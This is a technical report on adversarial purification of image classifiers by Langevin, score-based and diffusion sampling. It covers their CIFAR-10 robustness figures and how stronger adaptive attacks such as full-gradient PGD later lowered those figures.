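In most of the networks described so far, the dynamics repair damage caused by noise, but Langevin purification adds random noise at every step as it moves the image downhill on a learned energy. After enough steps, the image has lost most traces of its starting point, including the attacker's change. The classifier that receives the purified image can be an ordinary one, trained without any defence.

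The evidence for this account comes mainly from experiments by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) in *Stochastic Security*. Earlier Langevin purifiers had little success. One listed in the paper had 0.48 per cent accuracy under attack, while the paper's own purifier reached 54.90 per cent under an adaptive attack.

### Learning an energy from photographs

An energy-based model is a network with weights $\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a single number, the energy $U(x;\theta)$. The energy defines a probability density,

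$$p(x;\theta)=\frac{\exp\{-U(x;\theta)\}}{Z(\theta)},$$

so raising an image's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times less probable. The constant $Z(\theta)$ makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute it for images of 3,072 numbers, but it is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to $x$. The score is simply $-\nabla_x U$.

Training has to make real photographs probable. Hill and colleagues used the gradient

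$$\nabla_\theta L\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta U(X_i^+;\theta)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta U(X_i^-;\theta),$$

where the $X_i^+$ are training photographs and the $X_i^-$ are images sampled from the model itself. A step against this gradient lowers the energy of the photographs and raises the energy of the model's own images. If the model gives low energy to some smear of colour, its samples collect there, and the next steps raise the energy in that region. Once the samples are statistically like the photographs, the two terms cancel on average.

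Both the training samples and the purified images come from the Langevin update,

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_X U(X_k;\theta)+\tau z_k,\qquad z_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The gradient term is energy descent with step size $\tau^2/2$. The last term adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to each value in the image. Because the step size is half the noise variance, a long enough run with small steps visits each region of image space in proportion to its probability under $p$. Hill and colleagues set $\tau=0.01$, so each step multiplies the gradient by 0.00005 and adds noise of about 0.01 to image values that range from 0 to 1.

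The noise also keeps the image away from the minimum of the energy, where samples rarely fall in high dimensions. For example, almost all samples from a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. Hill and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the noise in their model. Too little noise gave oversaturated pictures, too much gave noisy ones, and only a narrow range around the strength used in training gave realistic ones.

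### Why long runs must stay realistic

During training, each chain of updates ran for 100 steps, starting from a bank of images saved from earlier chains. A model trained this way can produce good samples and still have the wrong energy. Erik Nijkamp and colleagues had found that this usually happens, and that the images look realistic after a short run but become oversaturated if the run continues, because the lowest-energy regions do not contain photographs. A purifier that runs for 1,500 steps on such an energy gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained to label.

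Hill and colleagues solved this by changing the optimiser partway through training. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, quickly produced realistic pictures from short runs but never from long ones. They used it for the first 50,000 batches, then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate for the next 100,000. In this second phase the short-run pictures hardly changed, and the long-run pictures gradually came to resemble them. The procedure needed a fifth of the computation that Nijkamp and colleagues had used.

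The control, the same network trained with Adam throughout, could not keep clean accuracy high over long purification runs, so its robust accuracy stayed low too.

### The experiments on CIFAR-10

The purifier $T(x)$ consists of $K$ Langevin steps starting from the image $x$. Because $T$ is random, one image can get different labels in different runs. Hill and colleagues therefore defined the output as an average,

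$$F(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

and estimated it from 150 independent runs per image. Some images changed their label from trial to trial when the average covered about ten runs, but were consistently right with 150. An evaluator who used only ten could record a successful attack where chance alone had produced the error.

Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch (2019) and Will Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) had already tested Langevin steps on learned energies as a defence. Hill and colleagues compared their model with these two earlier models under a classifier-only PGD attack at 8/255. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent. The 1,500-step figures for the earlier models come from 1,000 test images.

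| Energy model | Classifier alone | After 10 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for realistic long runs | 95.30 / 0.00 | 95.86 / 0.01 | 84.12 / 78.91 |
| Du and Mordatch | 47.14 / 32.19 | 48.85 / 36.74 | 48.7 / 37.5 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.82 / 9.29 | 90.93 / 12.55 | 75.5 / 23.8 |

The top row is good evidence that long sampling removes the effect of a perturbation. The attack didn't use the purifier's gradients, so masked gradients can't explain why 1,500 steps worked and 10 did not. Random noise alone is also unlikely to have moved the images back across the decision boundary, because ten steps add noise about as large per pixel as the perturbation, and they restored almost no labels.

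The earlier models gained much less. Hill and colleagues suspect the models' training is the cause, since both produce oversaturated pictures in long runs. Du and Mordatch avoided this by confining the run to a small ball around the incoming image. But the ball is centred on the attacked image, so part of the perturbation survives no matter how long the run lasts.

Hill and colleagues' adaptive attack combined BPDA and EOT, with the identity as the stand-in for the purifier. They averaged each gradient over 15 runs, ran each attack for up to 50 steps, and repeated it from five random starting points on the whole test set. Accuracy fell to 54.90 per cent, 24 points below the classifier-only figure. In their comparison, the standard adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8 per cent accuracy under PGD. In further tests on 1,000 images, most successes came within 50 steps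 and averaging more than 20 to 30 runs did not strengthen the attack, which suggested that it was close to its limit.

They also varied the number of purification steps, using a lighter version of the attack. Up to 100 steps gave almost no protection. Robust accuracy then rose slowly and levelled off at around 2,000 steps, while clean accuracy declined. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise.

The energy network is small, with fewer than 700,000 weights, and samples 20 to 30 times faster than the two earlier models. Running 1,500 steps on a batch of 100 images still took about 13 seconds on an RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 150 runs used to label one image take nearly 20 seconds. Running the adaptive attack once on the 10,000 test images took about two and a half days on four such cards.

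### Forgetting the picture but keeping its class

Hill and colleagues offer two explanations for the robustness. One is that after a long Langevin run, the final image depends little on the initial one. In the limit, the final image has distribution $p$ whatever the initial image was, so perturbing the initial image has no effect.

How fast this happens in a given direction of image space depends on how much natural images vary along it. If their standard deviation in that direction is $s$, so that the energy at displacement $x$ from the centre is $x^2/(2s^2)$, each Langevin step multiplies the expected displacement by $1-\tau^2/(2s^2)$. The table gives the share of an initial displacement that remains when $\tau=0.01$.

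| Spread $s$ of natural images | After 10 steps (%) | After 100 steps (%) | After 1,500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 61 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 88 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 95 | 43 |

Langevin sampling erases a perturbation within a few dozen steps along directions in which photographs hardly vary. If the harmful part of the perturbation lay in those directions, 100 steps would have given good protection, but they gave almost none. On this simple account, the attack acts largely in directions in which photographs vary more. A linear predictive coding purifier leaves the perturbation untouched in those directions, but Langevin sampling can remove it with more steps.

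But the process acts on the perturbation and the rest of the picture alike. In the example, it shrinks the photograph's own displacement from the centre by the same factor as the displacement the attacker added. The defence has to preserve some information about the photograph, because a run long enough to erase all of it would return a random photograph, and the classifier would do no better than guessing.

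According to Hill and colleagues, the run preserves information about the low-energy region where it started. Such a region is called metastable if a run explores it quickly but rarely leaves it. The double well from the worked example in the report's opening section shows how much these two time scales can differ. If the energy is rescaled so that the ridge has height $h$, a standard estimate puts the average time to cross it at about $8.9\,e^h$ times the time a run takes to lose information about its starting position within one hollow. The ratio is about 1,300 for a ridge of height 5 and almost 200,000 for a height of 10. For a long period between these times, the run's position still depends on which hollow it started in, but no longer on where in that hollow it started.

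Purification helps a classifier only if each energy basin lies within one class. Hill and colleagues trained the energy without labels and the classifier without the energy, so neither was trained to match the other. Even so, the classifier correctly labelled 84.12 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images after 1,500 sampling steps. The match between basins and classes varies with the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy was 92.23 per cent and robust accuracy was 67.55 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, clean accuracy was 51.66 per cent. They suggest that tasks that depend on precise detail would benefit from sampling that changes the image less.

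This explanation differs from the common one that attacked images are improbable and sampling moves them back among the probable ones. Hill and colleagues found that attacked images have only marginally higher energies than natural ones. Descent therefore has little to correct, and the random movement within the hollow probably accounts for most of the purification. The slope of the energy is more informative than its height. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) found that the length of the score, which measures the steepness of this slope, differs enough between natural and attacked images to help detect attacks.

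### Chaos and the attacker's gradient

The other explanation concerns how small differences develop during a run. Take two images separated by a tiny displacement $\delta X(0)$ and give both the same random numbers. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which they move apart:

$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\log\frac{|\delta X(t)|}{|\delta X(0)|}.$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, the distance between them grows exponentially and the dynamics are chaotic. Even an exponent of 0.01 per step would multiply a tiny distance more than three millionfold in 1,500 steps, though the distance can't grow beyond the size of the hollow.

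Hill and colleagues estimated the exponent at several noise strengths. It was zero for weak noise and became positive as the noise increased. The strength used for training and defence was just beyond this transition, so the dynamics were weakly chaotic. Hill and colleagues argue that this defeats BPDA because a small change in the perturbation between attack steps changes the purified image greatly and unpredictably, so the attacker cannot build on earlier progress.

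This explains why an attack might fail to find a harmful perturbation, but not why none should exist. The two are easy to confuse because both involve the same dynamics. Forgetting makes the average output $F(x)$ depend less on the starting image, which gives real robustness if the effect is strong enough. Chaos makes individual runs erratic and their gradients uninformative, but a perturbation within the attacker's budget may still give $F(x)$ the wrong label. This is gradient masking, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA and EOT to break earlier defences that relied on it.

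Attacking a defence with exact gradients does not establish that it is robust. Du and Mordatch, and Grathwohl and colleagues, had attacked their own defences by differentiating through every Langevin step. Hill and colleagues found that attacking the classifier alone did at least as much damage, and sometimes much more, and suggest that the complicated derivatives had obscured the gradient. If differentiating through 10 steps gives poor attack directions, differentiating through 1,500 is unlikely to give better ones. Hill and colleagues did not report such an attack on their own defence, which uses 1,500 noisy steps. The only adaptive attack on it replaced those steps with the identity function.

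The rise in robust accuracy with the number of steps is therefore ambiguous. More steps mean more forgetting, but they also make the identity a worse approximation of the purifier. The classifier-only attack doesn't use this approximation, so the 78.91 per cent accuracy under it supports the forgetting explanation, but only for perturbations computed without the purifier. The 54.90 per cent is an upper bound, and the study doesn't show how far below it the true figure lies.

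### Adding noise once, then climbing the score

Running 1,500 steps per image is slow, and this method's successors mostly try to achieve the same effect in fewer steps. *NAPPure* (2025) divides such purifiers into two parts, an estimate of the density or its gradient and a rule for updating the image, and Yoon and colleagues changed both.

They learned the score directly, by a method called denoising score matching. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a photograph $x$, giving $\tilde x$, and trains a network $s_\theta$ to minimise

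$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^4}\big\lVert \tilde x+\sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde x)-x\big\rVert^2 .$$

The network learns which way and how far to move a noisy image to recover the clean one. Yoon and colleagues expected this to suit purification better, because only the gradient matters at test time and an accurate energy can have an inaccurate gradient. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to an energy changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

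Their purifier first adds noise to the incoming image $x'$ and then follows the learned score without any further noise:

$$x_0=x'+\varepsilon,\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha_{t-1}\,s_\theta(x_{t-1}).$$

The step size $\alpha$ adapts to the image. A tiny trial step measures how quickly the score changes nearby, which gives an estimate of the distance to the local peak of the density. The real step covers 5 per cent of that distance. About 14 steps halve the distance, and about 45 reduce it to a tenth. The process stops when the score is nearly zero. The method averages the classifier's outputs over ten runs, each with fresh initial noise.

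The updates resemble energy descent, but the network was trained on several noise levels at once and outputs a direction for each image rather than an energy. These directions aren't guaranteed to be the gradient of any single energy, so there may be no quantity that decreases at every step. The process also doesn't sample from a distribution or become independent of its starting point as a long Langevin run does, so protection has to come from the initial noise and the network's ability to remove it.

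With $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.14 per cent on clean images, 80.24 per cent under a classifier-only attack, and 69.71 per cent under BPDA with EOT. The last figure is almost 15 points higher than that of Hill and colleagues. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.1 raised clean accuracy to 93.09 per cent and accuracy under the classifier-only attack to 85.45 per cent.

Without initial noise, the purifier kept 76.87 per cent accuracy under BPDA, apparently better than the version with noise. But SPSA, the query-based attack also used on CNN-F, reduced accuracy to 47.6 per cent, so the BPDA gradients must have been poor. With noise, SPSA was the weaker attack and left accuracy at 80.80 per cent. This is only partly reassuring, because noise in the purifier also makes SPSA's estimates less accurate.

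Yoon and colleagues explain the benefit of the noise by its size, saying that it is much larger than the perturbation and screens it out. The noise is larger in total length. With $\sigma=0.25$ it has an $L_2$ size of about 13.9, while an attack at 8/255 can have at most 1.74. But the noise spreads over 3,072 directions and contributes only about 0.25 along any one of them, so a full-size perturbation is seven times larger than the noise along the perturbation's own direction. The noise alone does not hide the perturbation, so the network must remove it, presumably because it looks more like noise than like part of a photograph.

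The same comparison limits the guarantee that comes with the initial noise. Adding Gaussian noise and taking the most frequent label is a known technique called randomised smoothing, and it provably tolerates any perturbation with an $L_2$ size up to

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If only two labels ever occur and $\sigma=0.25$, a radius of 0.5 requires the right label in 97.7 per cent of runs. A radius of 1.74, enough to cover every attack at 8/255, would allow an error in fewer than one run in a hundred billion. Yoon and colleagues estimated their certified accuracy from 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images, which could never establish such a rate. The guarantee is valuable because it does not depend on any attack,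 but it covers much smaller perturbations than the ones in the experiments.

### Diffusion: noise out, noise back

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, which learns a separate score for every noise level. Their method, DiffPure, mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in one step,

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,$$

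where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time $t^*$ goes from 0 to 1. It then removes the noise in small steps of length $\Delta t$, counting back from $t^*$ to 0:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t+\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x_t+2s_\theta(x_t,t)\big]\Delta t+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta t}\;z .$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The first term in brackets undoes the shrinking of the image, the score moves it towards more probable images, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise.

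The update looks like a Langevin step, but the score depends on $t$, so the energy landscape changes as the process runs. Heavy noise smooths the landscape and removes its smaller ridges. For example, if the data are just the points $1$ and $-1$, adding noise with standard deviation above 1 gives a density with a single peak at 0. As the noise level falls, the peak splits in two, and the sample ends up in one of them. Langevin sampling on a fixed energy has to cross a ridge to leave a minimum, while in diffusion the ridge is absent at first and returns as the noise falls.

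This makes the amount of noise critical. In the two-point example, noise of standard deviation 0.5 carries a point from $1$ past the midpoint in 2.3 per cent of runs, and noise of standard deviation 1 does so in 16 per cent. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting return to the wrong class "purification error". Averaging over runs helps only while the correct side is still more likely.

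Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after diffusing for time $t$, and $q_t$ that of attacked images. To support the method, Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how easily one can tell them apart, never increases with $t$. This holds for any two starting distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of trucks, so the theorem does not show that the perturbation disappears before the class does. At $t^*=0.1$, with the usual noise schedule, a full-size perturbation at 8/255 is still about ten times as large as the noise along its own direction. A companion theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the original, but the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself.

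The best $t^*$ therefore has to be found by experiment. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. At $t^*=0.1$, Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 81.40 per cent under BPDA with EOT on 512 test images. The table compares this result with those of the two earlier methods, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same type of classifier.

| | Long Langevin run | Score ascent after noise | Diffusion |
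|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | one fixed energy | one fixed field of directions | changes with the noise level |
| When noise enters | at every step | once, at the start | at the start and at every step back |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 84.12 | 86.14 | 89.02 |
| BPDA with EOT (%) | 54.90 | 69.71 | 81.40 |

The bottom row overstates the progress, because BPDA works better against some of these purifiers than others. Nie and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with EOT and gradients computed through the whole reverse process, and the same diffusion purifier's robust accuracy fell from 81.40 to 70.64 per cent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a likely reason. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so the identity approximates them poorly, though it works well for a blur or JPEG compression. Later evaluations have lowered the figures for score-based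 and diffusion purifiers further.

Nie and colleagues also compared three kinds of dynamics on the same diffusion model, measuring robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Langevin sampling on the single score for clean images, with the best settings from a search, reached 38.54 per cent. The full reverse process reached 70.64 per cent. A third version, which used all the noise levels but added no fresh noise during the reverse process, reached 39.86 per cent. They attribute the full process's advantage over Langevin sampling to the scores for many noise levels, which can handle a perturbed image better than a score learned for clean ones. Given the third result, the range of noise levels evidently isn't enough without randomness in the reverse process.

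The chaos argument's question remains open here: whether randomness makes the defence more robust or only weakens the attack used to test it. Nie and colleagues link the value of randomness to randomised smoothing, which would make it a real source of robustness. But randomness also makes the attacker's gradients noisier, and averaging over 20 runs may not fully compensate. Comparing accuracies under one attack cannot separate the two effects.

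### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work keeps the diffusion model and changes how it acts on the image. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding equal noise to every region makes it hard to remove the perturbation while preserving the content. Nguyen and colleagues add more noise than usual in both directions and apply a correction meant to keep the result between a minimum and a maximum distance from the original image. They report 44.23 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they call a record.

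Other methods add further guidance to purification. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, train a network to move an attacked image past its original and deeper into the correct class, and combine its output with the reverse diffusion. Using one such step as the training target raised the accuracy of an existing purifier under BPDA from 47.37 to 56.34 per cent. Apart from removing harmful perturbations, they also aim to make adaptive attacks require more computation. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, note that classifiers are often very confident about attacked images. They change the image to make the classifier less certain and then certain again, hoping that it settles on the right class the second time.

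Speed is another concern. *DBLP* (2025) distils the many steps of a diffusion purifier into a faster model, and *FlowPure* (2025) replaces diffusion with a continuous normalizing flow, a network that learns a smooth path from one distribution to another. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) addresses a different attack, tampering with the training images. The earlier system PureGen cleaned such images by sampling from an energy-based or diffusion model. *PUREVQ-GAN* describes both as too slow for large training sets and instead uses a network that compresses each image into a limited set of codes.

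A further group returns to something closer to energy descent. Likelihood maximisation, one of the methods that *FlowPure* uses for comparison, directly adjusts the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model. *TARO* does this with several noise levels at once. For two levels, each update moves the image towards

$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c),$$

where $u_c$ is the model's reconstruction after heavy noise and $u_f$ its reconstruction after light noise. The heavily noised version retains less of the perturbation but also less detail, and $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore. A value above 1 goes beyond the lightly noised version, exaggerating the difference between the two.

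Hoang and colleagues remove the randomness altogether. They criticise plain score ascent because it stops wherever the score is zero, which includes ridges and saddle points as well as peaks of the density. Their purifier instead searches a small neighbourhood of the input for the image with the lowest expected reconstruction error,

$$R(x;\sigma)=\mathbb E_{\Xi}\big\lVert \Xi+\sigma s(x+\sigma\Xi;\sigma)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \Xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

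$R$ measures how badly the model recovers $x$ after adding noise to it. For small $\sigma$ and an image of $d$ numbers, it is approximately $d+\sigma^2(\lVert s\rVert^2+2\nabla\!\cdot s)$. The last term distinguishes hollows in the energy from ridges, where the score is also zero. In the double well, $R$ is about $1+2\sigma^2$ on the ridge and $1-4\sigma^2$ at the bottom of a hollow. Hoang and colleagues also require $R$ to stay low when the image shifts slightly, which steers the search away from narrow dips caused by errors in the learned score. Because they draw the noise samples once and reuse them for every image, an attacker who knows the draws does not need to average over random noise.

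## Does the robustness survive an attacker who knows the dynamics?

Sceptics distrust the robustness results for purifiers, which usually come from the groups that built them. They argue that a robustness measurement is only as reliable as the best attack used to make it, because a poor attack raises the measured robust accuracy just as a good defence does. Poor attacks are likely when a purifier runs for many iterations. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents an attack on diffusion purifiers, attributes AutoAttack's failure against them to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Sceptics credit a purifier only with the accuracy that remains once an attacker has overcome all three problems.

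### Long loops, rough gradients and noise

To differentiate through $K$ steps of energy descent, an attacker multiplies $K$ matrices, one for each step:

$$\frac{\partial x_K}{\partial x_0}=\big(I-\eta\nabla^2E(x_{K-1})\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta\nabla^2E(x_0)\big).$$

With small steps, the product shrinks along directions in which the energy curves upwards and grows along those in which it curves downwards. In the double well with minima at $1$ and $-1$, an input of 0.1 starts just right of the peak at 0. The derivative of its purified value rises to about 4.8 after five steps, then falls below 0.001 after nine. An attacker who differentiates through all nine steps therefore gets a gradient near zero, although moving the input by little more than 0.1 would send it to the other minimum.

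Memory is also a practical obstacle, because standard software keeps the intermediate results of every step until it has computed the gradient. 1,500 steps therefore need about 1,500 times the memory of one. For years this pushed evaluators towards approximations.

A programming shortcut can also turn an exact attack into an approximate one. Each descent step uses the slope of the energy, so the step's derivative contains the energy's second derivative. If the software treats the slope as a constant, that term disappears and every matrix in the product becomes the identity. The evaluator then runs BPDA with the identity while believing they are differentiating through the purifier. *TARO* warns that wrongly differentiated inner loops can severely inflate robustness estimates.

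The identity approximates the purifier less well as the number of steps grows. Suppose that each step leaves 99 per cent of a perturbation along one direction and 90 per cent along another. After 10 steps, 90 per cent remains along the first and 35 per cent along the second. After 200 steps, 13 per cent remains along the first and almost nothing along the second. BPDA with the identity computes the gradient as if the whole perturbation survived in both directions. For an image, this can make the attack much weaker. If the classifier is equally sensitive to all 3,072 directions, and the purifier preserves 100 of them and erases the rest, the best perturbation of a given $L_2$ size lies entirely within those 100. A perturbation computed with the identity spreads over all 3,072 and has only $\sqrt{100/3072}$, or 18 per cent, of the best perturbation's effect.

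The approximation is also less accurate when a purifier changes even clean images substantially, as diffusion purifiers do, because the attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at an image noticeably different from the one they are perturbing.

Noise also adds random error to the attacker's gradient. Averaging over $N$ runs reduces this error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of averaging on four diffusion purifiers under 20-step PGD. The accuracy of DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, was 69.04 per cent when the attacker used one run per step and 55.96 per cent with ten. The other three lost between 12 and 13 points.

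These obstacles have misled evaluators since the earliest generative purifiers. PixelDefend moved an image towards a local peak of a learned density, and Defense-GAN replaced it with the nearest image a generator could produce. Hoang and colleagues recount that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner greatly reduced the accuracy of both with adaptive attacks in 2018. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke more published defences with attacks tailored to each.

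RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, gives little protection against such errors. It excludes randomised models and models that optimise during inference, because its fixed set of attacks can't evaluate them reliably. Most purifiers fall into one of these groups, so their designers also have to choose the attacks used to test them.

### Nine defences measured again

Croce and colleagues ran the broadest check, on nine defences that adapt to each incoming image. Some alter the image and others adjust the network's internal values. The researchers used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255. They mainly used APGD, a refined version of PGD, with several losses, and added BPDA or EOT where needed. The table gives each defence's reported robust accuracy, the robust accuracy they measured, the robust accuracy of the same classifier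 without the defence, and the time per prediction relative to that classifier.

| What the defence does | Reported (%) | Re-measured (%) | Classifier alone (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets features settle in a stable neural ODE | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects layer activities by closed-loop control | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Makes the classifier less confident | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
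| Makes the classifier more confident | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes the outputs for altered copies agree | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Moves one step towards what a discriminator accepts as clean | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the image is attacked | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores agreement between views of the image | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise, then climbs a learned score | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

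All nine reported figures were too high. The 34.5 per cent for closed-loop control comes from the researchers' own reproduction of a classifier-only test, for which the designers had reported about 50 per cent. In the five cases where the classifier was already robust, the defence added nothing. It helped in the other four, but three of those gains were between 3.7 and 5.6 points. The fourth was 33.7 points, from the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues. That was the only defence that clearly did much of what its designers had promised, and it took 176 times as long per prediction.

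An attacker can differentiate through that whole purifier by ordinary backpropagation, with no stand-in for its gradient, because the score network outputs the direction of movement directly. Croce and colleagues used only ten attack steps but averaged each gradient over 200 purification runs. A year later, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reported 33.48 per cent for the same purifier, almost the same as Croce and colleagues' result.

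In the original tests of the defence that makes altered copies agree, single-step FGSM often did more damage than PGD. This was a warning sign, because a well-aimed attack should not get weaker with more steps. Croce and colleagues attacked the defence with a form of BPDA that averages the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images, not only the final one. This pushed the whole path of purification towards a wrong label, and accuracy was 3.7 per cent after 1,000 attack steps. The double well suggests why the averaging might help, since the early states still respond strongly to the input when the final one hardly responds.

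The stable neural ODE is the closest of the nine to an attractor network. It passes the classifier's features through a differential equation whose equilibrium points are stable, so that a small displacement should die away. Its reported gain came partly from AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when an attack fails. The designers had attacked the classifier without the ODE and then tested the full system on the images AutoAttack returned. That classifier resisted most of the attacks, so most of those images were clean. When this test was repeated, accuracy was 60.9 per cent. When Croce and colleagues instead used the most damaging perturbation for each image, whether or not it had fooled the classifier, accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent. Lee and Kim used gradients through the full system and reduced accuracy to 49.28 per cent, against 53.69 per cent for the classifier alone,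 so the stable equilibrium points made this classifier easier to attack.

Logic alone shows that the defence that makes the classifier more confident can't add robustness. It raises the confidence in whatever label the classifier already prefers, so apart from rounding errors it never changes a label and can't correct one. The reported 79.2 per cent could only come from misleading gradients. An attack that uses only labels left both the defended and the undefended classifier at 66.6 per cent.

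The strongest exception was SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the detector-guided purifier raised accuracy from 10.5 to 29.1 per cent, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0 per cent. However, Croce and colleagues could get more than 40 per cent with standard adversarial training alone.

### The falling figure for DiffPure

Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using gradients through the complete purification process. To save memory, they computed these gradients with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the image's path by solving a second differential equation instead of storing it. This gives the exact gradient in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice the result depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

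They replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a shortened purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and is short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Its gradient only approximates that of the real purifier, but it was much more useful to the attacker. The table shows how the measured accuracy depended on the gradient and the attack. Lee and Kim produced the 2023 figures, using 200 steps and 20 runs per step for PGD.

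| Year | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | adjoint method | AutoAttack with EOT | 70.64 |
| 2023 | adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38 |
| 2023 | shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| 2023 | shortened purifier | PGD with EOT | 46.84 |
| 2026 | exact, by checkpointing | APGD with EOT | 42.75 |

The better gradient accounts for about 27 points, as the two PGD rows from 2023 show, and the choice of attack accounts for another 17. AutoAttack is the standard test for ordinary classifiers, but it was clearly weaker than plain PGD against this randomised one.

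BPDA was the weakest attack. Under BPDA, DiffPure kept 81.45 per cent, which agrees with the figure Nie and colleagues reported. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, kept 75.59 per cent under BPDA and 24.06 per cent under the surrogate attack. DISCO, which purifies with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18 per cent to zero.

*ADBM* (2024) found these re-evaluations still too lenient. The surrogate does not give the full gradient, and an earlier attack that did compute it used too few steps or averaged over too few runs. Hoang and colleagues quote a resulting figure of 42.2 per cent for DiffPure.

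The 2026 row comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026), which uses gradient checkpointing, a known method that needs less memory but takes more time. The forward pass saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step and discards the networks' intermediate values. The backward pass takes the steps in reverse order, recomputes each from its saved image and noise, and multiplies the derivatives together. The gradient is exact, and the graphics card never has to hold more than one step of the calculation, which removes the main excuse for approximations.

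The estimates from 2023 to 2026 lie between about 42 and 47 per cent when the attack is thorough. They were obtained with different gradients and different code, so their agreement makes a further collapse under the same limit less likely, though a better attack could still lower them. DiffPure's classifier has almost no robustness of its own, so purification still adds over 40 points, a little more than half of the gain that Nie and colleagues first reported.

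The table covers only perturbations limited to 8/255 in $L_\infty$ size. *DiffBreak*, an attack published in 2025, uses smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two pictures look. *TARO* reports that such changes can make standard diffusion purification collapse. The table leaves out these results because the attack doesn't respect the 8/255 limit, but attackers outside a laboratory don't have to respect it either.

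### Attacking the long Langevin run

The evidence for long Langevin runs had rested on a single adaptive test, in which Hill and colleagues measured 54.90 per cent accuracy under BPDA. Du and two colleagues, including Mitch Hill, who led the original work, have since attacked a purifier of this kind through all its steps. Their model, Smooth EBM, uses the same form of energy and the same Langevin update as the original.

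Its accuracy was 6.08 per cent under attack and 85.69 per cent on clean images, the latter close to the original defence's 84.12 per cent. The two systems may not use the same trained network, so the 6.08 per cent is not strictly a correction of the 54.90 per cent. But it leaves little reason to trust the higher figure until someone attacks that exact model in the same way.

This counts against both explanations of the defence. If chaos were the explanation, gradients through a long run should be useless, because small changes have erratic effects. But PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so even an enormous gradient is usable if the signs are consistent across runs. The attack averaged over 20 runs, and the signs were evidently consistent enough to be useful.

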